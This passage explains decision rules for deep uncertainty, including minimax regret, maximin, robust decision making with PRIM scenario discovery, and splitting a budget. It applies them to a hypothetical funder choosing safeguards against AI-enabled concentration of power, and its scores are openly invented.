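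Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared minimax regret with choosing the smallest worst cost, using random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options. Minimax regret gave an average cost of 0.3286, about 4% lower than the other rule's 0.3429. This is a modest advantage in a very simple test. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret in deciding which reinforcements of the electricity network to start, and *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used it to choose among 100 climate policies, each assessed in 100 versions of how the world might work.

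Unlike the largest regret, expected regret adds nothing to a comparison by expected payoff. The average regrets in the table are 5, 4.67 and 4.33, which rank the safeguards in the same order as their average payoffs. Anderson and Zachary show that this holds for any probabilities, because each option's expected regret is the same average best payoff minus that option's own average payoff.

### An option nobody picks can change the choice

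Luce and Raiffa quote three objections that Herman Chernoff made to minimax regret in 1954. First, he doubted that differences in payoff measure regret, since falling from 5 to 3 might not feel the same as falling from 11 to 9. This matters less to the funder, whose payoffs are all chances of the same outcome, though it would matter if lasting rule by a company were much worse than lasting rule by a president. Second, he objected that a tiny advantage in one scenario can outweigh a large advantage in another, which is also true of maximin.

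The objection he considered very serious was that an undesirable option can affect the choice among the others. To see how, suppose somebody proposes a fourth measure to the funder: campaigning for a ban on advanced AI throughout the government, including the army and the police. A president could hardly stage an AI-enabled coup without the machines, so the invented payoff in the executive takeover is 16. But AI companies would soon outgrow the state, so the ban scores −6 in the company takeover and −2 in gradual entrenchment. The best payoff in the executive takeover is now 16 instead of 8, and every other safeguard looks worse there:

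| Option | Company takeover | Executive takeover | Gradual entrenchment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | 0 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| Government limits | 12 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Watchdog tools | 7 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Ban on state AI | 16 | 0 | 6 | 16 |

The choice moves from watchdog tools to limits, even though the funder has learned nothing new about either and doesn't want the ban. Watchdog tools are still the choice under equal probabilities and maximin, since the ban averages 2.67 and has a worst payoff of −6.

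The original table has the same weakness even before an option is added. If the funder could buy only watchdog tools or limits, the largest regrets would be 6 for watchdog tools and 5 for limits, so limits would win. If the choice were between watchdog tools and audits, the largest regrets would be 7 and 6, so audits would win. Watchdog tools therefore lose to each alternative separately but win when all three are available, because the largest regret for audits occurs where limits do best, and the largest regret for limits occurs where audits do best.

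An obvious repair, choosing the option that beats every other in pairwise comparisons, can fail because there may be no such option. In Luce and Raiffa's example, the first of three options beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

Because the minimax regret choice depends on the menu, people can also manipulate it. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if somebody adds a suitable alternative. All three safeguards meet that condition. An advocate of audits could take the original table and propose nationalising the leading AI company, with invented payoffs of 16, −8 and 0. The largest regrets would become 12 for audits, 18 for limits, 13 for watchdog tools and 16 for nationalisation. Audits would win even if nobody took nationalisation seriously.

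Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, examined which basic requirements each rule satisfies, and Luce and Raiffa set out the fuller results he published in 1954. Milnor listed ten requirements and found that every rule breaks at least one. Assigning equal probabilities fails because listing a scenario twice can change the choice. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule fail because adding the same amount to every payoff in one scenario can change it. Hurwicz's rule can also score a coin toss between two equally good options below either of them. Minimax regret fails only the requirement that adding new options must not change the ranking of the old ones.

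Anderson and Zachary show that no version of regret lets a funder rank two options independently of the others without in effect assigning probabilities to the scenarios. If a third option gets better in one scenario, the regrets of the first two in that scenario rise by the same amount. For their ranking never to change when this happens, the rule has to add up regrets with fixed weights on the scenarios, and those weights behave exactly like probabilities.

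### The defenders' reply

Defenders of minimax regret deny that the ban is irrelevant. With the ban, a funder could take 16 points off the risk in the executive takeover scenario, whereas the best option known before would take off 8. They argue that if we judge a choice by how far it falls short of what was possible, our judgment should change when we learn that more was possible.

They also replace Chernoff's condition with a weaker one, under which a new option can't change the choice if some existing option does at least as well in each scenario, unless people choose the new option itself. A fourth safeguard with payoffs of 2, 1 and 3 would change nothing, because it is never the best. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this protects minimax regret from the decoy effect, a sales trick in which a clearly inferior product makes a similar one look attractive. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for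 minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats violations of Chernoff's condition as the mark of ambiguity, to be expected from somebody who does not know the probabilities. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps the weaker condition in a version of minimax regret meant to give consistent choices as data arrive.

Manski's more radical answer is that people should care less about consistency between choices they will never face. The funder chooses from one actual menu, and how it would have chosen from another doesn't affect how well the money works. From this "actualist" perspective, a sensible choice must avoid dominated options, but maximising expected value has no special status.

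Sometimes a new option does carry information. In another example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon because the steak might be bad. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner hates both but concludes that the restaurant must be good and switches to steak. Likewise, if respected constitutional lawyers proposed the ban on state AI, the funder might conclude that an executive takeover was more likely than it had thought. It should then revise its view of the scenarios explicitly, rather than let the new option change its choice through the regret table.

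The defenders' reply is persuasive for options the funder could buy. If the ban is achievable on this budget, passing it up is a real loss in the executive takeover scenario and belongs in the calculation. The reply is much weaker for measures that nobody could carry out, and campaigners can always invent one. The funder should therefore settle the list of options before calculating any regrets and include only those it would be willing and able to fund.

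### Whether to do without probabilities

Besides the dispute over which rule to use, there is a larger one about whether anyone should make decisions like this without probabilities.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin. He thought it made sense when three conditions hold together: nobody can give reliable probabilities, the person choosing cares little about gains above the secure minimum, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether these conditions can guide regulators. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, means that people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

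One objection to maximin is that Rawls's conditions make it trivial, since everybody would avoid a catastrophe if doing so cost almost nothing. Real precautions are expensive, and Sunstein points out that a society facing twenty potential catastrophes could spend everything on the first and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain to occur. Economists have also objected that only somebody infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this because it assumes that the gains are likely and the disasters unlikely, and under Knightian uncertainty nobody knows those probabilities.

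Sunstein offers a limited defence of maximin, which he finds most attractive when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and choosing the safer option does not mean giving up a great deal. Judging these conditions requires only a rough idea of how much better or worse the outcomes are, not their probabilities.

This test doesn't clearly support maximin for the hypothetical funder. Choosing watchdog tools over audits raises the worst payoff by 6 points, from −4 to 2, but lowers the best payoff by 6 points, from 10 to 4. Choosing them over limits raises the worst payoff and lowers the best by 4 points each. The funder also doesn't meet Rawls's second condition, since it cares a lot whether it takes 4 points off the risk or 10. Maximin would be easier to justify if the funder thought causing harm was worse than failing to prevent the same amount of harm. Many people think so,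 but this is a moral view, and the funder should state it as one.

One objection to minimax regret is that it is an extreme form of ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. An ambiguity-averse person would, for example, rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. *Maximin Safety* notes that both maximin and minimax regret imply this preference. Anderson and Zachary's mathematics shows how extreme it can be. A funder could list every set of probabilities it considers possible, find each safeguard's highest expected regret across the list, and pick the safeguard for which that figure is lowest. If the list includes every possible set of probabilities, even a 100% chance of one scenario, this procedure is identical to minimax regret, which therefore gives an absurdly confident prediction as much influence as a moderate one.

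A funder can soften this by ruling out some probabilities. Suppose it is confident that each scenario has at least a 20% chance (another invented figure). The highest expected regrets are then 7.8 for audits, 7.6 for limits and 5.4 for watchdog tools, so watchdog tools remain the choice. Adding the ban still changes the choice to limits, but only by a narrow margin (9.2 against 9.8). *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops a finer version that weights each set of probabilities, so that implausible ones count for less.

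Bayesians would use a single set of probabilities. They argue that some probabilities are always better than none, because anyone who makes a choice is already acting on an implicit guess and may as well examine it. Savage took this position in 1954, three years after proposing minimax regret. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected value, measured in utility, with some set of personal probabilities. Anderson and Zachary conclude that any rule without implied probabilities must break at least one of these axioms.

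Luce and Raiffa describe a way to get such probabilities from someone. The funder imagines winning a prize if the executive takeover turns out to be the true scenario, and compares this with holding a lottery ticket for the same prize. If a ticket with a 30% chance of winning seems just as good, the funder's probability is 30%. The funder repeats this for the other scenarios and, when the answers don't add up to 100%, revises them until they do. Critics reply that if people could forget their answers and start over, they might easily arrive at quite different numbers.

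Sunstein accepts that choices reveal such probabilities but denies that this makes the numbers worth acting on. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers. A political scientist could probably be persuaded to give odds on whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, an example Sunstein takes from the philosopher Jon Elster, but nobody would plan around those odds.

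Any precise probability for a company takeover would be largely made up, but the funder still knows something about the risk. The forecast by nonplus, for example, assigned much less of the total risk to routes involving only a company leader than to routes involving a head of government. A funder who finds that reasoning plausible should discount the 10 that makes audits attractive, even if it doesn't trust the exact figures. Sunstein also thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation and that people can usually at least put bounds on a probability.

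One old compromise uses a best guess without relying on it entirely. Luce and Raiffa attribute it to the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who in 1952 proposed choosing the option with the best expected result, subject to a limit on how badly it could turn out, measured by regret. With the earlier guess of 50%, 25% and 25%, the funder would buy audits if it could tolerate a regret of 12. If it could tolerate no more than 10, audits and limits would both be ruled out, and it would buy watchdog tools. The funder can then debate the more manageable question of whether a possible shortfall of 12 points is acceptable.

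### What the funder should report

A funder who publishes only "watchdog tools came first" hides most of what a critic would need to know. It should report the choice under each rule, along with what somebody would have to believe for that rule to be the right one:

| Rule | Choice among three safeguards | Choice with the ban added | What the funder has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value (50%, 25%, 25%) | Audits | Audits | The probabilities are good enough to act on |
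| Equal probabilities | Watchdog tools | Watchdog tools | The scenarios are equally likely as listed |
| Maximin | Watchdog tools | Watchdog tools | Only the worst payoff matters, measured against doing nothing |
| Hurwicz | Watchdog tools if α is above 0.5, audits if below | Watchdog tools if α is above 0.6, the ban if below | α reflects the funder's real attitude, and middling payoffs don't matter |
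| Minimax regret | Watchdog tools | Limits | Falling short of the best option is what matters, and the menu is right |

Equal probabilities, maximin and minimax regret all favour watchdog tools, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be because they all use the same nine invented scores. The report should therefore include the margins, since watchdog tools lead by only a third of a point under equal probabilities. It should also list every option the funder considered, identify who proposed each one, and show whether removing it would change the minimax regret choice. In the original table, removing either audits or limits would change that choice.

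## Testing the choice against many possible futures

The comparisons so far used the nine invented scores as if they were correct. But the judges' ranges for one of them, audits in an executive takeover, ran from −12 to 3. Before spending its budget on watchdog tools, the hypothetical funder should find out how wrong the scores would have to be for another safeguard to be a better choice, and in what circumstances the tools would fail.

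Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for testing a plan against many possible futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND, an American research organisation, around 2000. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) traces it to two older techniques. In scenario planning, people prepare for a few detailed stories about the future, often just two or three, because more would be unmanageable. In assumption-based planning, they look for the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false. RDM adds a computer, which can test a plan in thousands of futures.

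### How the method works

The first step is to frame the decision. The analysts and decision-makers write down what they are uncertain about, which options they have, how they will measure success, and how the result depends on the option and the circumstances. They usually turn this last part into a computer model. They need to agree on which circumstances are plausible, but not on which are likely.

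The analysts then run every option through the model many times, varying the uncertain quantities, and look for the conditions under which each option falls short. This search is called scenario discovery. In this method, a scenario is often a group of simulated futures with something in common, such as expensive oil and slow growth, whereas the funder's scenarios are the three columns of its table. Finally, the analysts revise the options to cope with the conditions they found and run everything again.

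Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of a climate policy study from 2000, in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as tax carbon. Robalino and Lempert built a model in which many different people and firms decide how to use energy, and their decisions affect the economy and one another's later choices. They compared a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together.

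The analysts could fix some of the model's inputs quite precisely, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide (280 parts per million), but could only place others within a range. There were far too many combinations to try them all, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest. The analysts then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, held the others at their average values, and calculated each policy's regret in each future.

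The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either new technologies became much cheaper with scale or people learned about them by using them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was preferable for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that behaved in these ways. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large, so a government could choose it without estimating either probability exactly, as long as it thought neither was small. The last step in such an analysis is to search the full set of combinations for counterexamples that the 1,611 might have missed.

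### Finding the conditions for failure

With five inputs and over a thousand futures, nobody can find the pattern in the failures by reading a table, so analysts usually use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) describes it step by step.

The analysts draw combinations of inputs at random, giving every value in a range the same chance, and mark each run 1 if the plan fails and 0 if it succeeds. Each run is a point in a box with one dimension for each input. PRIM tries cutting a thin slice off each end of each dimension, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining points. It repeats this "peeling" until few points remain. A second stage, "pasting", expands the box for as long as the proportion of failures does not fall. The final box gives a short rule, for example that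 a reservoir runs dry when rainfall drops by more than a tenth and the population grows by more than a fifth.

Two numbers describe how good such a rule is:

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

A rule has high density if most of the futures it flags are failures, and high coverage if it flags most of the failures. Shrinking the box usually raises density but lowers coverage, so PRIM returns the whole sequence of boxes, and someone who knows the subject chooses among them.

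EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a free software package, applies PRIM to 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. The first box it finds contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so the density is 100%, up from 10% in the full set. The coverage is only 51%, because the box misses the other 44 cases of interest. The box also has conditions on six inputs, which is a lot for a busy official to remember.

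Arzamasov found that when PRIM has few runs to work from, the boxes it draws are largely random, so another batch of runs from the same model might give quite a different rule. Arzamasov proposes training a second, faster model on the existing runs and using it to predict the results of many more. In experiments, this cut the number of simulations needed by 75% on average. It helps when each simulation is slow, but it can't correct errors in how the simulation represents the world.

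### Working through the invented table

The funder has no simulation, but it can follow the same steps by hand. Suppose it considers a safeguard good enough if it lowers the risk by at least one percentage point in every scenario. Audits and limits fail this standard because each backfires in one of the takeovers. Watchdog tools, whose lowest score is 2, are the only single safeguard that passes.

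Watchdog tools would also pass a two-point standard, but no option would pass a three-point one. A funder who considered anything below five points a waste of money would instead favor audits or limits, which each exceed five in one scenario, while watchdog tools fall short of it in all of them.

The funder can next ask how far each score would have to move to change its choice. Under minimax regret, watchdog tools won with a largest regret of 7, against 12 for audits. But if the score of −4 for audits in the executive takeover were really above 1, their largest regret would fall below 7 and they would replace watchdog tools. Here are the equivalent figures for the other scores in the two takeovers, changing one at a time:

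| Score | Now | The choice changes if the score is | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, company takeover | 10 | above 15 | Audits |
| | | below 4 | Limits |
| Audits, executive takeover | −4 | above 1 | Audits |
| Limits, company takeover | −2 | above 3 | Limits |
| Limits, executive takeover | 8 | above 14 | Limits |
| | | below 3 | Audits |
| Watchdog tools, company takeover | 3 | below −2 | Audits or limits (tied) |
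| Watchdog tools, executive takeover | 2 | below −4 | Audits or limits (tied) |

Each of the three scores for gradual entrenchment would have to be wrong by more than 13 points to change the choice, so the funder doesn't need to refine them. Any other score would have to be wrong by more than 5 points. If the funder gives the futures equal probabilities, the choice is much more sensitive to errors in the scores, because limits overtake watchdog tools when any one of the scores for limits rises by more than one point.

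An error of just over 5 points in any one of five scores in the table could change the choice, so the funder has to use the judges' ranges to decide which scores to research. The score for audits in the executive takeover is worth researching because its range includes the critical value of 1 and research could help settle the judges' disagreement about whether AI companies would resist an abusive president. If a score's whole range lies on one side of its critical value, research on it won't affect the choice, however uncertain the score is.

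The funder shouldn't expect much from the research, however. Only Judge C's range goes above 1, and even C's best guess was −1. Under maximin the answer wouldn't matter, because audits score 1 in gradual entrenchment, while the worst payoff for watchdog tools is 2.

Changing one score at a time can also make a choice look safer than it is. Suppose that in the executive takeover, audits really score −1 and limits score 5 instead of 8. Each score has moved by only 3 points, but the largest regret for audits is now 6, the lowest of any option. RDM therefore varies all the uncertain quantities together.

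Scenario discovery requires the funder to go further and say what a score depends on. Take the 2 for watchdog tools in the executive takeover, which depends on whether officials enforce court rulings and whether the executive copies the tools. Suppose that the tools would take 6 points off the risk if officials enforced every ruling, and proportionately less if they enforced fewer, while copying could add up to 2 points of risk:

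payoff = 6 × (share of rulings enforced) − 2 × (extent of copying)

With both quantities at 50%, the payoff is 3 − 1 = 2, as in the decision table. Letting each take five values gives 25 futures, all as invented as the formula:

| Rulings enforced | No copying | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 (fail) | −0.5 (fail) | −1 (fail) | −1.5 (fail) | −2 (fail) |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 (fail) | 0 (fail) | −0.5 (fail) |
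| 50% | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

Watchdog tools miss the one-point standard in 8 of the 25 futures, or 32%. To peel the table by hand, the funder first removes the bottom row, which contains no failures, and the density rises to 40%. Removing the next two rows up leaves ten futures, eight of which are failures, so the density rises to 80% and the coverage is still 100%. Removing the two columns with the least copying then leaves six futures, all of them failures, which raises the density to 100% but lowers the coverage to 75%.

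An algorithm that always took the biggest immediate gain would have made a worse last cut by removing the 25% row. The five remaining futures would all fail, but coverage would be only 63%. Analysts reduce this problem in practice by cutting thin slices, so that no single cut matters much, which is why PRIM has "patient" in its name.

Watchdog tools do badly if officials enforce a quarter of court rulings or fewer, especially if the executive also gets at least half the possible benefit from copying. This result depends on the invented 6 and 2, and anyone who thinks copying is more dangerous can change those numbers and repeat the exercise.

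The last step is to revise the plan. Perhaps courts could run the tools on their own secure computers, so that copying never exceeded 25%. That would reduce the failures from eight to five. In all five, officials enforce none of the rulings, which better tools can't fix. The funder would also need to pay for a way to get rulings carried out, such as law-following AI in the ministries that receive them.

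### Is "good enough" a sensible standard?

RDM's developers sometimes describe it as only a way to frame a decision, leaving the choice to the people responsible. But they also recommend a rule for choosing, called robust satisficing, which is to prefer the option that performs acceptably across the widest range of futures. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough instead of searching for the best.

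The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad think the rule deserves a serious defence. The main argument for it is that a policy can be ideal under somebody's best-guess probabilities but disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. The rule also takes account of moderate views, unlike rules that depend only on the extremes.

One challenge to the rule is that it may implicitly assume probabilities. Saying that a plan succeeds in "most" futures requires counting them, and counting treats each as equally important. An early definition of robustness, from 1972, gives the same answers as assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes and scoring each one 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not.

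Watchdog tools pass in 17 of the funder's 25 futures, or 68%, but this does not mean they have a 68% chance of working, because the share depends on which futures the funder listed. Suppose a critic expects presidents to intimidate most officials, and so replaces the five levels of enforcement with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The formula is the same, but the tools now fail in 19 of the 25 futures instead of 8. The boundary between success and failure stays the same. At the highest level of copying, for example, the tools work only if officials enforce at least half of all rulings, whichever futures are listed. The conditions for failure are therefore more useful to report than the share of futures in which a plan passes.

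Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible defence of a version of the rule that counts sets of probabilities instead of futures. If the evidence supports only a spread of probabilities, with no single correct set within it, measuring how much of the spread favours a plan isn't the same as giving a probability that the plan will succeed. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. The defence also doesn't help anyone who counts futures directly, as most RDM studies do, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

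The other challenge is to explain why someone who wants a robust choice should settle for good enough when they could look for the option that comes out best under the widest range of probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to elections, in which every plausible set of probabilities is a voter. Looking for the option that is most often best is like holding an election where each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing is like approval voting, where people may vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

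Ordinary elections suffer from vote-splitting. If 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may divide 30–30 and the tax alone will win. Under approval voting, most of those supporters would back both versions. This matters for policy because people can divide almost any option into as many variants as they like.

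The argument works only if "good enough" is a fixed level. RDM's developers usually define it by regret, reasoning that leaders don't want to look foolish in hindsight. Under that definition, however, a new option can change which of the old ones are acceptable. Adding the proposed ban on government AI, for instance, switched the minimax regret choice from watchdog tools to limits. With the fixed standard of one point, the ban fails in two scenarios and the results for the other options don't change.

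Mogensen and Thorstad add that regret is a poor guide to catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and the regret was therefore zero. The same is true of a small group gaining permanent control. The one-point standard covers only the reduction in risk, so a funder who takes this seriously should set its standard for the risk that remains. With the starting risks invented earlier, even audits leave a 30% chance of a lasting company takeover. If the funder required the remaining risk to be below 25% in every scenario, no single safeguard would meet that standard.

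This defence is fairly modest, since it shows an advantage over only one rival rule. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that other voting methods, which need no threshold for approval, might be better. They also point out that nobody can check the rule's track record, because the results of the long-term policies people have chosen with it are not yet known. A funder can reasonably use the rule to eliminate options that fail in too many futures, then choose among those that remain on other grounds.

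### Different measures of robustness

Analysts can mean different things when they call a plan robust. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, show that most measures of robustness result from three decisions. The analyst decides what to record in each future (performance, regret, or whether the plan meets a standard), which futures to include, and how to combine the results into one number. For example, maximin and minimax regret both include only the worst future, but maximin uses the plan's performance there and minimax regret uses its regret. A satisficing measure includes every future and counts those in which the plan meets the standard.

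McPhail and colleagues compared these and other measures using three studies of water management. In southern Adelaide they had 72 plans for expanding the water supply and 125 futures. At Lake Como in Italy there were 19 ways of operating the lake and 28 futures, and on an imaginary Dutch river there were 11 flood-protection plans and 3,000 futures. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures agreed on which was more robust:

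| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Dutch river, flood damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Maximin and equal probabilities | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Maximin and best case only | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% |

For a planner worried about floods at Lake Como, maximin and minimax regret would have ranked the plans in nearly the same order. In Adelaide the two rules disagreed about more than half of the pairs of plans. McPhail and colleagues explain that measures tend to agree if analysts calculate them in similar ways, or if one plan beats another fairly consistently across futures. They are likely to disagree if the better plan often changes from one future to another.

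Each of the funder's safeguards comes first in one scenario, so their ranking changes from one scenario to another. If the funder looked only at best cases, it would rank audits first, limits second and watchdog tools last, the reverse of the maximin ranking.

People's idea of robustness can also change over time. In *Is robustness really robust?*, Giuliani and Castelletti (2016) studied how the operator of Lake Como, who has to balance irrigation against flood control, might become more or less cautious after a run of good or bad years. The system's simulated performance varied considerably with the measure of robustness. When they assumed the wrong level of caution, they generally underestimated how well the system would perform. They recommend treating the definition of robustness as one of the uncertainties in the analysis.

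A funder can follow this advice with little effort by choosing its main measure before it sees any results and reporting at least one other measure as well. If its board would panic after a visible failure and switch to the option with the best worst case, the funder should know that before it commits to a plan that depends on the board staying calm.

### The closest attempt in AI policy

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank that built five AI scenarios from two variables, has used them to test policies. In *Plateau*, AI progress slows. In *Big AI*, a few firms dominate, and in *Arms Race*, the United States and China compete for the lead. In *Diplomacy*, an incident or a warning brings governments together, and in *Takeoff*, AI systems automate their own development. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, published in 2026, starts with more than forty policies for Europe and keeps twenty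 that CFG expects to perform well in all five scenarios.

Seven members of CFG's staff scored each policy independently. They rated its urgency, political feasibility and difficulty from 1 to 3, and noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable or might do harm. They also stated how confident they were in recommending it and picked their ten favourites. CFG kept policies that seemed strong across the scenarios, and gave extra weight to those that scored well on both confidence and top-ten votes. It flagged a policy as potentially controversial, but did not necessarily reject it, if three or more evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on the scenario.

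CFG gives its results in words rather than numbers. It judges a unified European capital market, for example, critical in *Big AI* and *Arms Race*, essential in *Takeoff*, important in *Diplomacy*, and valuable but less urgent in *Plateau*. Another of the twenty policies, investment in deliberation platforms, community fact-checking and the detection of synthetic media, has much in common with watchdog tools. But the exercise was about Europe's strategic position in general, so a policy's place on the list is not evidence that it would prevent power concentration.

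CFG acknowledges that it relied on expert judgement instead of quantitative modelling, and it describes the scores as indicative. All seven evaluators also worked for the organisation that wrote the scenarios, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders would be. The scoring is still a quick way to cut a long list to a manageable length and to expose policies that colleagues consider dangerous in some futures. The flag is a particularly good idea because an average would hide the concerns of three evaluators if the other four were enthusiastic.

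By design, a policy stayed on the list only if it was useful in several futures, and CFG warns that important but highly specific measures may be missing. This rule would probably have removed the hypothetical funder's audits, even though they have the highest score in the funder's table.

CFG also insists that its twenty policies should be adopted together. A jointly governed European AI laboratory, for instance, needs computing power from the proposed special zones for data centres, and CFG argues that carrying out only part of the programme could leave Europe with fragments that can't compete. This may be true in some cases, but the scoring can't support it. Evaluators rated the policies one at a time, and CFG concedes in its method notes that the framework doesn't capture how one policy's value depends on another. Testing the claim would require comparing the full set with partial versions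 of it. If CFG is right, the plan is also more fragile, because it could fail if a single parliament rejects one policy.

A simulation could make those comparisons. It could also vary several conditions at once and find the point where a policy stops working, whereas an evaluator can say only that the policy is "less critical" in some scenario. But it would not add any new facts about the world. If CFG's staff supplied the relationships in the model, the results would still rest on their opinions, though critics could more easily see which ones.

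Several writers have proposed using these methods for AI governance. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the methods to AI governance researchers and recommends simulations that model society and technology together. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues more broadly that relying on predictions in a fast-changing world can undermine trust and good decisions, and that experts should work through many models with the people affected. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments draw up a broad set of AI scenarios, list the capabilities each would require, and use RDM to choose among those capabilities. It would give priority to capabilities that are valuable in many futures and to cheap protection against the worst ones.

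Nobody appears to have published an RDM analysis of power concentration. One obstacle is the difficulty of setting plausible ranges for the model's inputs. Robalino and Lempert could draw on atmospheric measurements and decades of economic data to set theirs, but nobody has measured how often officials enforce court rulings against a president who commands an AI workforce. Ranges for such quantities would have to come from judges like the funder's three, and would be wide.

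A small study would still be feasible. The 25 futures varied what one of the nine scores depends on. The funder could extend this to all nine by writing down what each score depends on, asking the judges for ranges, and having a computer vary everything together. Judge A could assume that a company would defy the president and Judge C that it would give in, and they could see whether their disagreement changes which safeguard the funder should buy.

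## Dividing the budget among safeguards

So far the hypothetical funder has had to spend everything on one safeguard. If it can divide the money, audits and limits look much better, because each does well in the takeover where the other backfires.

Suppose that effects are proportional to spending, so that half the budget buys half of a safeguard's benefit and half of its harm. Spending half on audits and half on limits then gives these payoffs:

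- Company takeover: (10 − 2) ÷ 2 = 4
- Executive takeover: (−4 + 8) ÷ 2 = 2
- Gradual entrenchment: (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5

Splitting the budget between the two safeguards lowers the risk in every scenario, while spending it all on either one would raise the risk in at least one scenario. This split is a hedged portfolio, meaning that some safeguards do well in scenarios where others do badly. Its largest regret is 6, compared with 7 for watchdog tools alone. These figures are calculated from invented scores.

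### Why two cautious rules disagree

Minimax regret picked watchdog tools when the funder could buy only one safeguard. Once the funder can mix, the same rule gives them nothing. To see why, let *a*, *l* and *w* be the shares of the budget for audits, limits and watchdog tools. No mixture can beat the best single safeguard in a given scenario, so the best payoffs are still 10, 8 and 4, and the regrets in the two takeovers are:

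regret in the company takeover = 12*l* + 7*w*

regret in the executive takeover = 12*a* + 6*w*

These add up to 12(*a* + *l*) + 13*w*, which equals 12 + *w* because the shares sum to 1. The larger of two numbers is never less than half their sum, so the largest regret is at least 6 + *w*/2. The half-and-half split has a largest regret of exactly 6, and spending anything on watchdog tools would raise the lower bound above that.

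Maximin leads to a different mixture, with about 20% of the budget on audits, 32% on limits and 48% on watchdog tools. The funder reaches it by shifting money towards whichever scenario has the lowest payoff until all three payoffs are equal, which guarantees 2.76 points in every scenario.

| Division of the budget | Company takeover | Executive takeover | Gradual entrenchment | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
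|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on watchdog tools | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Half audits, half limits | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Maximin mixture | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 7.24 |
| A third on each | 3.67 | 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 6.33 |

The two rules disagree because of gradual entrenchment. No safeguard takes more than 4 points off the risk there, so neglecting it can't cause much regret, and minimax regret in effect depends only on the takeovers. Maximin depends on the payoff itself, and the half-and-half split has its lowest payoff in gradual entrenchment, where watchdog tools do best. The maximin mixture has the best worst-case payoff, but it has a larger regret than watchdog tools alone.

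A funder shouldn't take the exact shares seriously. If watchdog tools scored one point more in each takeover, their share under minimax regret would rise from zero to 92% of the budget, with the rest going to audits. Even when the budget can be split, the result still depends on which options are considered. If the proposed ban on government AI were back on the list, the minimax regret split would be 56% for the ban and 44% for audits, which slightly raises the risk in gradual entrenchment.

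An even split is less delicate. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a summary of work by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, explains that when every option is highly and about equally uncertain, dividing the money evenly comes close to maximising the lowest expected value. Keeping the money is also an uncertain option, so it would get an equal share at most, and uncertainty does not justify doing nothing. In the funder's table, an even three-way split has the same worst payoff as watchdog tools alone and a lower maximum regret.

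### Manski's rule for two options

Charles Manski has worked out how minimax regret divides a budget between two options. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he imagines a new disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save either everyone or no one. If it gives each treatment to half the people, it is certain to save half. Manski thinks people could reasonably defend either policy.

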